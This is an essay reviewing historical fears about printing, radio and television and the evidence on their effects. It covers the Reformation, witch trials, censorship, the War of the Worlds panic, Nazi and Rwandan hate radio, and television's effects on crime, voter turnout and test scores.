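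The growth of cities with presses may also be a poor guide to print's effect on Europe as a whole. More people died in these cities than were born there, so they grew by attracting migrants. A town with a press may have gained people who would otherwise have settled in the next town. In that case city figures would show a large effect and national figures none, which is what economists found. Dittmar's shares of 18 and 68 per cent depend on his assumption that presses did not slow the growth of other towns, though he cites evidence for it.

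The gains were also uneven. Among the 202 cities with the fullest records, the advantage of having an early press was very large in ports and too small to detect elsewhere, although only 16 of the ports had one. Dittmar argues that ports gained more because printers sold merchants hundreds of manuals on interest, exchange rates and bookkeeping, which were worth most where long-distance trade was cheap. In a simple comparison over three centuries, the advantage of printing cities shrinks to 7 points, and in Germany printing cities grew more slowly than the rest. He attributes much of the German result to the Thirty Years War of 1618–1648, a conflict between Protestants and Catholics that printing may have helped to cause.

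### Printing and the Reformation

Churchmen feared that printers would spread heresy. According to Catholic World Report's *When the Church condemned books*, Innocent VIII, pope from 1484 to 1492, ordered printers to get Church approval before publishing books, and Leo X repeated the order in 1515, probably because printers had ignored it. Yet the Church was the printers' best customer. Pettegree notes that half of all books published between 1450 and 1520 were biblical, liturgical or devotional. Printers especially valued orders for indulgence certificates, which the Church gave donors to certify remission of punishment for sin, because they were single sheets and the client paid cash.

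After Luther attacked indulgences in 1517, several of the printers who had produced the indulgence certificates soon began printing his works. Printers had put out 615 editions of them by April 1521. Wittenberg's presses averaged eight books a year before 1517 and ninety a year over the next thirty years. Zhao examined 186 of Luther's pamphlets that printers issued in more than one city, and found that towns over 400 kilometres from Wittenberg printed them, on average, only about a month later than closer towns. Luther's works spread too fast for any pope to stop them by the old method of burning manuscripts.

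Rulers feared revolt as well as heresy. After Protestants put up printed posters against the Mass in Paris and other towns in October 1534, Francis I briefly banned all printing in France, on pain of hanging.

Heresy certainly spread in print, but it might have spread without it. The book historians Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin, who admired the press, called it "ridiculous" to treat the Reformation as a product of printing. Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, tested the connection across the cities of western and central Europe. Before any adjustment, cities with an early press were if anything less likely to turn Protestant, since many were in Catholic countries such as Italy. Rubin then controlled for size, universities, bishops and distance from the reformers' bases in Wittenberg and Zürich, and used distance from Mainz as an instrument for having an early press. He estimated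 that an early press made a city 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530 and 29 points more likely by 1600. The published version, Rubin (2014), put the 1600 effect at 29 points or more.

Rubin's instrument has the same weakness as Dittmar's, and the role of rulers complicates his explanation. Cantoni (2012), in *Adopting a New Religion*, argues that whether a German lord converted depended less on access to Protestant ideas than on the risk of offending the Catholic emperor, which was smaller if a strong neighbour had already converted. Cantoni also relied on distance, in his case from Wittenberg. When Zhao repeated the analysis with 25 other places, nearness to 24 of them, including Rome, appeared to make a city more likely to turn Protestant.

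*New media and competition* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2019) offers better evidence, from a study of how printing firms competed in European cities between 1454 and 1600. When a firm's owner died early, its output collapsed, but new firms moved in and the city usually ended up with more competition than before. The timing of these deaths had little to do with whether a town was about to turn Protestant, so they come close to a natural experiment. Dittmar and Seabold found that Protestant ideas spread more where several printers were competing when Luther began to publish. Those cities were also more likely to pass laws providing for public schooling and poor relief. One more firm in a city lowered book prices there by 25 per cent.

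Their result suggests that the press helped the Reformation, but it also supports Johns's view that the press's effects depended on how people organised the trade. Towns with a single printer had the same technology as towns with several competing printers, but produced less Protestant literature. The finding applies mainly to Germany, and Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the Book*, doubt that the German pattern holds for other countries.

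Protestantism played a part in the Dutch revolt against Spain and in decades of civil war in France. Rulers were right to expect trouble from the new religion, but it is much harder to say how much of that trouble the press caused.

### Printing and the witch trials

Witch trials may have been one of printing's deadliest effects, and De Strata, Trithemius and Gessner did not foresee them. Between 1450 and 1750 European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about 45,000 of them. People had believed in witches for centuries, but for most of the Middle Ages the authorities had prosecuted them only occasionally. *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe* (Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao, 2024) argues that printed witch-hunting manuals helped make prosecutions more common.

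A new theory held that witches conspired with the devil and were not just village sorcerers. It took shape before printing, but at first only small circles of theologians and inquisitors knew it. In 1487 the inquisitor Heinrich Kramer published *Malleus maleficarum*, a handbook that explained the theory and how judges should interrogate and convict. Thirteen more editions had appeared by 1520. Doten-Snitker and colleagues traced trials and the publication of such manuals across 553 cities in Central Europe between 1400 and 1679. They found that cities took up witch trials after the manuals appeared, and that trials in one city made its neighbours more likely to begin their own.

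The evidence here is weaker than for competition among printers, because the manuals were not published at times and places set by chance. Printers issued another fifteen editions of the *Malleus* between 1574 and 1620, but they may have been meeting demand created by the trials. Doten-Snitker and colleagues allow for bad harvests, weak governments and religious rivalry, which also contributed to the persecution, and present the manuals as one cause among several.

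Requiring prior approval would not have stopped Kramer. He printed his book with an endorsement from theologians in Cologne and a papal decree against witchcraft. The decree came from Innocent VIII, who also wanted the Church to approve books before they reached the public.

### What censorship cost

After the Reformation the papacy turned to stricter control. Paul III revived the Roman Inquisition in 1542, and in 1559 Paul IV issued an Index of forbidden books that applied to the whole Church. The Index stayed in force until 1966, according to EBSCO's *Paul III Establishes the Index of Prohibited Books*. Censors targeted fiction, poetry and popular prayer books as well as Protestant theology, and UAB's *Books, Readers, Printers* describes how reading and writing themselves came to seem risky.

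In *Freedom of the Press?*, Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert digitised the Church's lists of forbidden books to find out whether the ban worked. They conclude that it reduced the printing of forbidden authors, as the Church intended, but also slowed the spread of knowledge and the growth of cities. In a plain-language account of the project, the CAGE Research Centre (2022) adds that censorship encouraged creative people to leave for places that resisted it. Freer cities elsewhere therefore gained some of what Italy lost, so comparing them with Italy would overstate the harm to Europe as a whole.

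Economists have also modelled what Italian scholars might have written without censorship. In their simulation, suppressing 19 per cent of books with unorthodox ideas was enough to cut the share of unorthodox authors from 51 per cent in 1470–1550 to 24 per cent in 1680–1750. Censored writers lost readers and influence, so later scholars had less reason to follow them. Censorship lowered average output per scholar by 34 per cent on a logarithmic scale. About half of the loss came from the missing books, and the other half from talented people turning to safer work, which a list of banned titles would not show. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how scholars choose their subjects.

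### Which fears came true

The fear of heresy visibly came true within a few years of 1517. Economists did not measure how much the press contributed until about five centuries later, and they still disagree about the amount. Other fears took longer to judge or remain untested.

| Fear | What happened | How long it took to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Printers would spread heresy (popes from the 1480s) | True, though the press's share is in dispute | A few years for the spread, about 500 for the first estimates of the press's share |
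| Paper books would not last (Trithemius, 1492) | False | About 200 years, the lifespan he gave them |
| Too many books would bring confusion or barbarism (Gessner, 1545; Baillet, 1685) | The abundance was real, the barbarism never came | Several generations |
| Cheap books and novels would corrupt the young (de Strata, about 1473; German critics, 1780s–1790s) | Unknown | Nobody has been able to test it |
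| *Werther* would cause a wave of suicides (from 1774) | A few imitations are plausible, an epidemic is not established | More than 200 years for a careful review |

The waits were long because Dittmar and Rubin needed catalogues of early printing and population estimates for hundreds of cities, which historians finished assembling only in the twentieth century. No such records exist for the novel readers of the 1790s, so more time will not make a similar study possible.

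## What was feared from radio, and what did radio do?

Radio's critics in the 1930s and 1940s had two main fears. Parents and doctors thought that crime and horror serials were harming children, while journalists and politicians thought that a gifted speaker could use radio to drive a nation to act rashly. The fear for children faded, though no one had settled whether it was right. Economists properly tested the political fear about eighty years later and found it partly justified.

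### Crime serials and nervous children

In the mid-1930s, children in New York homes with a radio listened for one to three hours a day. In *Chills and thrills*, a review of magazines and journals from the 1930s and 1940s, Dennis found that the possible harm done by radio "thrillers" was one of the medium's most publicised issues. Parents complained of nightmares, and some writers called the serials instruction manuals for crime. Orben cites a *New York Times* article warning that the body needed rest and could not "be kept up at the jazz rate forever".

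Mary Preston, the paediatrician who likened young fans of radio crime to alcoholics, offered what looked like medical evidence. She studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 for *Children's Reactions to Movie Horrors and Radio Crime* (1941), and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio or at the cinema. The children who listened and watched most were more nervous and fearful than the others, had worse general health, and ate and slept less well.

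Preston's comparison can't show that the dramas caused any of this. Anxious children who sleep badly may be more likely to stay up listening to the radio, and parents who are lax about bedtimes may also be lax about meals. She also counted films and radio together, so her figures don't isolate the effect of radio. Her use of "addiction" is doubtful too, because the diagnosis fit more than half the children in her study and may simply describe a popular pastime.

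Her opponents had no better evidence. In 1939 a Queensland judge criticised thrillers for their effect on the young, and a Dr Martin, director of the Australian Institute of Psychology, answered him in *Horrors Appeal To Small Boys*. Martin said he had grown up on cowboy stories and did not think such things did "the slightest harm to the average healthy youngster", though he made an exception for the occasional "psychopathic listener". The popular argument relied much more on theory than on tests. Many of the experts whom American magazines consulted drew on psychoanalysis, including the idea of catharsis, which holds that people release a dangerous feeling by experiencing it through a story. By that theory, a frightening serial might do a child good, while Preston believed it created a craving.

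By the late 1940s the tone had softened. Josette Frank worked for the Child Study Association, whose director had called radio an intruder in 1935. In a pamphlet for parents, Frank (1949) treated radio, films and comics as things a family could manage, and expected people to learn to use them "as we have learned to use books". One American series of the time, *House of Mystery*, was designed to give children horror in a form that would be good for them.

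Then television took over the evening audience, and the American networks dropped their last regular radio dramas in 1962. Children switched to television, and the worry shifted to it too. The worry about radio ended because the listeners left, which doesn't show that it was a false alarm. Preston may well have been wrong, but nobody showed it, and by then researchers had lost the chance to compare children who heard the thrillers with similar children who did not.

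### The night of the Martians

For people who feared radio's power over adults, the favourite example was *The War of the Worlds*, which CBS broadcast on the evening of Sunday 30 October 1938. Orson Welles, then 23, and his Mercury Theatre company adapted H. G. Wells's novel about a Martian invasion as a series of news bulletins from New Jersey.

According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Infamous “War of the Worlds” Radio Broadcast Was a Magnificent Fluke*, nobody in the company expected to fool anyone. The scriptwriter, Howard Koch, found the novel dull and tried to get out of adapting it, and one of the actors told a radio critic that the show would "probably bore you to death". To save the show, the company made the bulletins longer and more realistic. The actor who played the reporter at the landing site listened over and over to a recording of the announcer who watched the *Hindenburg*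 airship burn. The actor who played the Secretary of the Interior imitated President Roosevelt.

The rewriting also delayed the station break, when an announcer would remind the audience that this was a play. Listeners expected a break on the half-hour during drama but not during urgent news, so its absence at half past eight seemed to confirm that the invasion was real. The break came about two-thirds of the way through, and people who had missed the opening had to wait almost forty minutes for a disclaimer. In surveys afterwards, between 40 and 50 per cent of listeners said they had tuned in late.

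The next morning, the *New York Times* described "a wave of mass hysteria" among thousands of listeners, many of whom had fled their homes (reprinted in The Old Radio Times' *75th War of the Worlds Anniversary issue*, 2013). The Arizona Daily Star's *Hysteria Sweeps Nation When Radio Reports Mythical War* reported that people prayed in groups in Birmingham, Alabama, and that weeping women in Memphis telephoned for the facts. Within days, the columnist Dorothy Thompson wrote that Welles had done more to explain Hitlerism than all the reasonable men who had written about it, because he had shown how a few voices and some sound effects could terrify a population.

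### Cantril's million

Hadley Cantril, a Princeton psychologist who specialised in propaganda, put a number on the panic. Cantril (1940), in *The Invasion from Mars*, drew on 135 interviews, mostly with people he had chosen because the broadcast had upset them, and on several surveys. He settled on an audience of about 6 million. Around 28 per cent of listeners in a national poll had taken the play for news, and about 70 per cent of those said that it had frightened or disturbed them:

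6,000,000 × 0.28 × 0.70 ≈ 1,200,000

The American Institute of Public Opinion conducted the poll six weeks after the broadcast, when the press had already covered the panic widely. Some people may have remembered more fear than they had felt, or remembered listening to a programme they had only heard about. Cantril admitted that the publicity could have affected the answers, and that the poll implied an audience more than twice as large as any other measure did.

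Readers then took Cantril's figure to mean more than it did. The media historian W. Joseph Campbell points out in *The ombudsman agrees* (2013) that Cantril never estimated how many people acted on their fear, and that being "disturbed" or "excited" by a play is not the same as panicking. Yet *Radio*, *Time* magazine's review of the book, described 1.2 million listeners who "ran for the exits", watched the road for Martians or otherwise behaved oddly.

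### How many people ran?

The C. E. Hooper company telephoned 5,000 households that evening for its regular ratings. Only 2 per cent said they were listening to Welles or to a play, and none said they were listening to a news broadcast. Most of the radio audience had tuned in to the ventriloquist Edgar Bergen on another network. The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow made these ratings central to their 2013 Slate article, which called the panic "so tiny as to be practically immeasurable" on the night of the broadcast.

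None of the households Hooper reached said they were listening to news, which damages Cantril's case more than the small audience does. Two per cent of 5,000 is about a hundred households. If 28 per cent of listeners had taken the play for news, about twenty-eight of those households should have said so. A few calls may have come before the Martians landed, and families who fled would not have answered the telephone, but these are unlikely to explain why none did. According to the Star Tribune's *'War of the Worlds'*, staff at a newspaper on Long Island, close to the supposed invasion, telephoned fifty people that night and found four who were listening, none of them upset.

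Reports of casualties did not hold up either. Cantril's own researchers followed up a rumour that a hospital in Newark had treated several people for shock, and found it untrue. Six New York hospitals had no record of anyone brought in because of the broadcast, and no one has confirmed a death linked to it.

Pooley and Socolow blame the newspapers, which had lost advertising to radio and so had a motive to portray it as irresponsible. The trade journal *Editor & Publisher* did use the occasion to question whether radio was "competent to perform the news job". But a motive doesn't prove bad faith, and Smithsonian magazine gives a simpler explanation for the first headlines. Frightened listeners rang newspaper offices to ask what was happening, and journalists with a few hours to fill a front page took the many calls as a sign of nationwide panic. Papers in Chicago and Salt Lake City reported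 finding no local panic. Most of the press dropped the story within a day or two, which suggests that editors weren't running a campaign and that the country hadn't been in chaos.

The fullest evidence on how listeners behaved comes from A. Brad Schwartz's book *Broadcast Hysteria* (2015), for which he read 1,974 surviving letters about the programme. Schwartz had previously co-written a television documentary that Pooley and Socolow attacked for repeating the legend. According to Socolow's review of the book, Reason's *Fake News and False Memories*, six of the letter writers had fled their homes and at least thirteen more had been ready to. Far more people wrote to praise the show than to condemn it. The number of letters was not large for the time, since one frightening episode of the horror series *Lights Out* had brought in 50,000.

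Nobody knows how many Americans were frightened enough to run outside. Pooley and Socolow (2018), in *When Historians Traffic in Fake News*, conclude that on a generous reading it was fewer than fifty, but that is too precise. Six letters can prove that six people fled, but others may have been too embarrassed to tell the network that they had run from a radio play. Some people also fled without hearing the broadcast. Campbell describes listeners who frightened others by bursting into churches and taverns and shouting that the country was under attack.

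### What can be said for Cantril

Cantril had a fair reason to prefer the later poll. Hooper could reach only homes with a telephone, and in 1940 fewer than half of American households had one. Households without one were poorer, and Cantril found that listeners with less schooling were more likely to believe the bulletins, so the ratings missed many of the people most likely to be fooled. Pooley and Socolow also acknowledge in Slate that nobody collected data specific enough to show how many listeners switched to Welles from other programmes.

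Cantril's estimate of how many people were frightened did the most to support the legend of all-powerful radio, but he thought radio's power depended on the listener. He spent most of his book on why some listeners believed the broadcast and others did not. Many people checked, either by turning the dial to see whether other stations had the story or by noticing that the Martians could not have crossed space and beaten the army in half an hour. Those who failed to check, or checked badly, tended to be less educated, more anxious or more worried about money. A Macmillan textbook credits him with arguing against the "hypodermic needle" model, the idea that media inject a belief into a passive audience. Pooley and Socolow (2013), in *Checking Up on The Invasion from Mars*, agree after working through the archives, and treat the study as an early part of a long effort to show that media influence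 is complicated.

Schwartz told Michigan Public (2015) that "the hysteria existed but it was smaller than people tend to think," which seems about right. Even on Cantril's figures, nearly three-quarters of the audience knew they were listening to a play, and the people it frightened made up less than 1 per cent of the population.

### Radio and the Nazi vote

In *The Invasion from Mars*, his review of Cantril's book, Orwell was struck by how closely unhappiness was linked to a readiness to believe the incredible. He suspected that a similar state of mind had led whole nations to embrace a saviour. But an hour of fear about a Martian invasion is poor evidence of how people vote, and nobody in 1940 had a good way to separate the effect of a demagogue's broadcasts from that of the grievances that made people tune in.

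Economists eventually found a natural experiment in differences in radio reception. A listener's politics affect which station she chooses, but the strength of the signal at her house depends on where engineers put the transmitter and what stands in between. Researchers can therefore compare how similar places with good and bad reception voted.

Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used this approach to study radio as political control of it changed. At the end of the 1920s the government of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between the wars, began to broadcast political news that favoured its own side. The Nazi vote then grew more slowly in areas with access to radio than elsewhere. Nationally, it still rose from under 3 per cent in 1928 to 37 per cent in July 1932, so the republic's broadcasts at best slowed its growth slightly.

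Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took over the stations. In the five weeks before the election of 5 March, in which the Nazis won 44 per cent of the vote, access to radio helped them instead of hurting them. Adena and colleagues found that radio then brought in new party members and, once the dictatorship was secure, encouraged people to attack Jews and denounce them to the authorities.

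Other differences between places with good reception and places without it could explain some of these results. Places with good reception were often closer to big cities, for instance, and Adena and colleagues could adjust only for differences they could measure. A fixed difference between places would not explain why the same signal hurt the Nazis under one government and helped them weeks later under another, but something else that changed in those weeks could. The Nazis were also beating up opponents and closing newspapers, and if they did this more thoroughly in places with good reception, the estimate for March 1933 overstates radio's effect. Because the data describe places, they cannot be used to identify which individuals changed their minds.

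The effect of antisemitic broadcasts depended heavily on what listeners had believed before radio. Adena and colleagues inferred those beliefs from much older evidence, such as whether a town had attacked its Jews during the Black Death. Propaganda worked best where hatred of Jews had a long history, and it made persecution worse there. Where there was no such history, the broadcasts backfired, making people less likely to act against Jews than people in similar places with poor reception. This is nearly the opposite of what Thompson had feared, since Nazi radio did not convert everyone within range.

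### Father Coughlin's two points

The United States had its own radio demagogue, Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit whose weekly programme drew tens of millions of listeners. He backed Franklin Roosevelt in 1932, then turned against him and promoted a third-party candidate, William Lemke, in the 1936 presidential election. Later in the decade his broadcasts became openly antisemitic.

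Tianyi Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, measured Coughlin's effect on voters. Wang compared counties by the strength of Coughlin's signal, allowing for how strong it would have been over flat ground, so that the remaining differences came from hills between the transmitter and the county. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure cut Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote by about two percentage points, and by more in counties with more Catholics. Wang also compared how the same counties voted before and after Coughlin turned against Roosevelt, and found a similar effect. That check matters because hilly counties may differ from flat ones in many ways, but few of those differences would have started to reduce Roosevelt's vote between 1932 and 1936.

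Two points would decide a close election, but Roosevelt took 61 per cent of the vote and carried all but two states. Lemke, for whom Coughlin had promised nine million votes, received fewer than one million. Coughlin seems to have been better at damaging a politician than at building support for one. The estimate is the difference between more and less exposed counties, not a national total, so it leaves out any effect Coughlin had on the whole country at once, such as by pushing Roosevelt to change his policies.

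Wang also found that counties with more exposure in the late 1930s were more likely to have a branch of the German American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation, and bought fewer war bonds during the Second World War.

As in Germany, access to transmitters mattered. CBS dropped Coughlin in 1931, and he stayed on the air by buying time from individual stations. In 1939 the broadcasters' trade association adopted a code that restricted the sale of airtime to controversial speakers. Within about a year he was off the air because stations had stopped selling him time, not because his audience had suddenly deserted him.

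### Hate radio in Rwanda

The most serious charge against any radio station concerns RTLM, a private Rwandan station with close ties to extremists in the ruling party. Between April and July 1994, soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians killed at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. RTLM urged the killers on and sometimes named people to hunt down.

In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), David Yanagizawa-Drott compared Rwandan villages that could hear the radio station RTLM with nearby villages that could not because hills blocked the signal. He measured participation in the genocide by how many people in each village were prosecuted for violence in the *gacaca*, the community courts set up afterward. He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, roughly a tenth of the total, to the station. Broadcasts heard in one village also raised participation in the villages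 around it, and these spillovers accounted for more of the militia violence than direct exposure did.

In *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), the political scientist Scott Straus had already argued that radio had a marginal effect, mainly by emboldening hardliners and making it clear who was in charge. RTLM's signal was patchy in the countryside, where most Rwandans lived. The places where killing started first did not match those with the best reception, and many of the most inflammatory broadcasts came after much of the killing was over. Straus had also interviewed about two hundred convicted perpetrators. Most said that other men had recruited them face to face, and they mentioned fear of the advancing Tutsi-led rebels and pressure from neighbours far more than anything they had heard on the air.

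Gordon Danning's *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (2018) later questioned whether an available signal is a good enough measure of exposure, since many villagers had no radio or listened to something else. The court records are also a weak point because the trials depended on witnesses. A village where the killers left no survivors may have produced fewer prosecutions than one where some people survived.

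Straus and Yanagizawa-Drott disagree less than their titles suggest. If the station accounted for a tenth of the perpetrators, nine in ten would have taken part without it, which fits what the prisoners told Straus. A man recruited by militiamen from the next village would not have mentioned the radio either, even if its broadcasts had prompted them to come. But these indirect effects are the hardest part of Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate to check, because they depend on whether he correctly modelled how violence spread from place to place.

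The size of the effect bore on a decision American officials faced in May 1994, when they considered jamming RTLM from an aircraft. A Pentagon memorandum, written a month after the killing began, put the cost at about $8,500 an hour and advised against jamming as ineffective and expensive. If Yanagizawa-Drott is even roughly right, silencing the station before the killing began might have kept tens of thousands of people from joining in, though most of the genocide would have gone ahead.

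## What was feared from television, and what did television do?

Television took over radio's evening audience in the 1950s, and radio's critics soon turned to television. By 1950, American households with a set were already watching more than four and a half hours a day, so people worried about what viewers had given up to watch as well as what they saw.

Doctors and politicians thought children would copy the violence on the screen, and parents and teachers thought viewing would harm reading and schoolwork. Many people blamed television when average verbal scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, fell in the 1970s. Critics described viewers as passive, or even drugged. The education writer Alfie Kohn mentions a sports medicine journal that asked whether "TV addiction" was linked to childhood obesity, and assumed that the addiction existed.

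Neil Postman, who taught communication at New York University, argued in *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985) that television turned news, politics, religion and schooling into entertainment. He worried more about serious programmes than silly ones. He thought even *Sesame Street*, which taught letters and numbers to preschoolers, trained children to expect school to amuse them. In *Bowling Alone* (2000), the political scientist Robert Putnam reported that Americans had been leaving clubs, seeing less of their friends and voting less since the 1960s, and he held television partly responsible.

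*Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow, 2006) quotes optimistic early observers who predicted that television would bring an "infinite broadening of the democratic process" and prove "a better medium for truth".

### Children with and without a set

The first researchers compared children who had television with children who did not. In 1950 and 1951 Eleanor Maccoby surveyed 622 children in Boston and matched the two groups by age, sex and social class. *Does Television Rot Your Brain?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) reports that the children with television went to bed almost half an hour later, did less homework and spent over an hour less a day in active play.

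In Britain, Hilde Himmelweit, A. N. Oppenheim and Pamela Vince published a larger study, *Television and the Child*, in 1958. They matched more than 900 pairs of children, and in Norwich they also questioned children before the local transmitter opened and again afterwards. The Norwich comparison was important because families who buy a set early may already differ from their neighbours. According to Orben, the study found that television neither made children more aggressive nor dominated their lives.

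In 1959 Wilbur Schramm, Jack Lyle and Edwin Parker surveyed two similar towns in western Canada, only one of which had television. First-graders there watched for an hour and 40 minutes a day. Compared with children in the other town, they spent 35 fewer minutes on radio, 33 on play, 20 on reading and films, and 13 on sleep. These reductions total 101 minutes, almost exactly the time they spent watching. Reading time fell less than radio or play time, although sixth-graders also spent 15 fewer minutes on homework.

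In the 1970s, Tannis MacBeth Williams found a small Canadian town, which she called Notel, that was about to get its first television signal. Her team studied it before the signal came and two years later, along with two similar towns that already had television. After television arrived, children in Notel became more aggressive on the playground, young readers lost their lead over children in the other towns, and people took part less in clubs and sports.

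Williams's results support several of the fears, but only one town changed, so a new head teacher or the loss of a few keen organisers there could have produced some of the same differences. Olken (2009), in *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*, points out that Putnam relied on this single study for evidence that television caused people to withdraw from community life.

### The violence inquiries

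American politicians began to investigate television violence in 1952, when a House subcommittee held hearings on violence and other objectionable content in radio and television programmes. The Senate subcommittee that questioned the publishers of horror comics turned to broadcasters in 1954. In 1968, after the murders of Martin Luther King and Robert Kennedy, President Johnson appointed a national commission on violence. Its Media Task Force concluded that television violence was "one major contributory factor" to consider in explaining violence in America.

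The task force had laboratory experiments and counts of violent acts in a sample of programmes. In the best-known experiment, the psychologist Albert Bandura showed nursery-school children a film of an adult hitting an inflatable doll, and many then hit the doll too. This shows that children can learn an act from a screen, but it is weak evidence that they will attack people years later. Orben argues that the task force lacked good evidence and that findings such as Himmelweit's did little to calm anyone.

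In 1972 a committee advising the Surgeon General, which had about a million dollars for new research, reported more cautiously. It found tentative signs that violent programmes made some children more aggressive, mainly those already inclined that way. Critics had a reason to distrust this caution, because broadcasters had vetoed seven proposed members of the committee. In 1982 the National Institute of Mental Health, a government research agency, reviewed another decade of work and said most researchers now agreed that television violence led to aggression. But many of the studies behind this agreement were short experiments, or surveys in which aggressive children might simply have preferred violent programmes.

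Some doctors were willing to go further than the evidence. A 1989 editorial in the journal *Pediatrics*, quoted by Orben, warned colleagues against playing down television's effects just because the literature lacked "straightforward, statistically validated research". Waiting for perfect proof can be a mistake, but a doctor who reasons this way won't change their mind when a study finds no effect.

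The psychiatrist Brandon Centerwall made the boldest claim, that television raised murder rates. He compared the rates among white people in the United States and Canada with those in South Africa, which had no television until 1975. Between 1945 and 1974 the North American rates nearly doubled, while South Africa's fell slightly. Reason's *TV or Not TV?* (1993) objects that Centerwall studied only the arrival of television, not violent programmes. Three countries are also too few to isolate the effect of television, since they differed in many other ways. The legal scholars Franklin Zimring and Gordon Hawkins later pointed out that murder did not surge in France, Germany, Italy or Japan as television spread there.

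### How a licence freeze helped researchers

A planning mistake gave researchers a better comparison. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, approved commercial television in July 1941, but the war soon halted the building of stations. Between 1946 and 1948 the FCC issued more than 100 new licences. It then realised it had put neighbouring stations too close together, so their signals interfered, and in September 1948 it stopped issuing licences while it redrew the plan. The freeze lasted until April 1952. As a result, some cities had television years before others that might otherwise have got it at about the same time.

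Slate explains the logic with Seattle, which got television in 1948, and Denver, which got it in 1952. Suppose each city had instead added lead to its water that year. Seattle's children would later score lower on tests than Denver's, and within Denver the younger children would score lower than the older ones, who had spent more of their childhood without lead. If television harmed learning, test scores should show the same pattern.

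Broadcasters went first to the largest and richest markets, so the order in which cities got television was not random. Counties that had a station before 1945 were on average 60 per cent urban, against 26 per cent for those that waited until 1952 or later. Gentzkow dealt with this by comparing rural counties within range of a big city's signal, which reached roughly 100 miles, with equally rural counties that had no big city nearby. Newton County in Indiana, for example, had no urban population and only 27 people per square mile, but it got television when Chicago did because it was within range.

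### Crime

*Impact of the Introduction of Television on Crime in the United States* (Hennigan, Heath and colleagues, 1984) used the freeze to test the fear that television would increase crime. If it did, crime should have risen around 1951 in places that got television early, and by a similar amount around 1955 in places that got it late. The researchers looked for both rises in city figures and again in state figures, making four tests. They found no consistent effect on violent crime, burglary or car theft, but larceny (theft without force or a break-in) rose in all four tests.

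Calder and colleagues (1982) tentatively blamed the larceny on television's advertisements and well-off families, which may have made viewers feel deprived, but they did not test this explanation. Thieves were probably not copying what they saw, since crime shows portrayed larceny much less often than violence. The result also doesn't rule out that television caused violence, because a small effect on a rare crime such as murder would be hard to detect, and children who grew up with television were still too young in 1955 to commit many crimes.

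Steven Levitt and Stephen Dubner of Freakonomics compared violent crime in cities that got television early and cities that got it late. The two groups had similar rates beforehand, but by 1970 the rate in the early cities was twice as high. The early cities were also bigger, and crime rose fastest in big cities during the 1960s, so the gap probably exaggerates television's effect.

### Voting and village life

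Gentzkow found that television lowered turnout, most clearly in congressional elections held between presidential ones. Each year of television cut turnout in these midterm elections by about 0.2 percentage points. By 1970 the total loss outside the South was about 5.6 points, and turnout there fell by 11 points between the 1950s and the last two decades of the century:

5.6 / 11 ≈ 0.5

Television therefore accounts for about half of the decline in midterm voting. It may also account for a quarter of the decline in presidential voting, but that effect was not clearly different from zero. The midterm figure is also uncertain, because other reasonable calculations give losses from 4.1 to 9.5 points.

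He thinks this happened because television drew people away from better sources of political news. Before 1963, the evening news on NBC and CBS lasted fifteen minutes, and the text of a 1950s national bulletin would have filled three columns of a newspaper's front page. Local races got very little coverage. In a 1952 survey, people in counties with television were about 11 percentage points less likely to have read about the campaign in a newspaper, 28 points less likely to have followed it on the radio, and 25 points less likely to be able to name the congressional candidate they planned to vote for. The survey covers a single year, so it can't show what the same counties were like before television, but the pattern fits the larger drop in midterm voting.

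In Norway, by contrast, *The Impact of State Television on Voter Turnout* (2016) found that television could increase political participation. The paper followed the spread of public television there in the 1960s and 1970s, when the date a district got a signal depended mostly on its geography. Norwegians had a public broadcaster, while Americans had commercial networks that offered far more entertainment than news.

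Olken tested Putnam's wider claim about community life in more than 600 villages in rural Java, Indonesia, where some villages received more television channels than others because of the mountains. For each extra channel, people watched seven more minutes of television a day. They also listened to seven more minutes of radio, probably because places with good television reception also had good radio reception. A typical village had 179 groups, such as savings clubs, prayer groups and neighbourhood associations. With each extra channel, villages had about 7 per cent fewer groups, adults took part in about 4 per cent fewer kinds of activity, and people said they trusted others less.

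Olken found a similar pattern across rural Indonesia after private stations began broadcasting in 1993. Each extra channel made a person 2.4 percentage points less likely to take part in any organisation over three months. Because he compared the same areas before and after the new channels arrived, lasting differences between mountain and lowland villages can't explain this result. But he could not separate television's effect from radio's.

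Putnam had argued in earlier work that places with weak community ties are also badly governed. Olken tested this by sending observers to meetings about village road projects and engineers to estimate what the roads had actually cost. Villages with better television reception had lower attendance at meetings, but no more theft and no less discussion of corruption. Putnam seems to have been right that television keeps people at home, but in Java this did not increase corruption in the road projects.

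### Test scores

Children who watch more television tend to do worse at school, but they also tend to come from poorer and less educated families. *Is the 'Idiot's Box' raising idiocy?* found a link between more viewing and worse school performance among American children aged 5 to 10 in the late 1990s and early 2000s, but it disappeared after accounting for the traits of the parents and children.

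*Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2008) used the freeze to avoid the problem. It uses 1965 test results for about 300,000 pupils in the sixth, ninth and twelfth grades. In a city that got television in 1954, the sixth-graders had grown up with it, while the twelfth-graders had reached school age without it. Comparing grades within each city, and then comparing those gaps across cities, cancels out lasting differences between cities.

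They estimated that each additional year of television before school raised scores by about 0.02 standard deviations, which is close to nothing. The margin of error rules out a loss of more than about 0.03 a year. Over five preschool years, television could still have lowered a child's scores by up to 0.15 standard deviations, or about 2 IQ points, so the study rules out severe harm but not a small amount. In reading and general knowledge, the gains were largest for children whose families did not mainly speak English at home, whose mothers had not finished high school, or who were not white. For these children, television may have offered more English than whatever it replaced.

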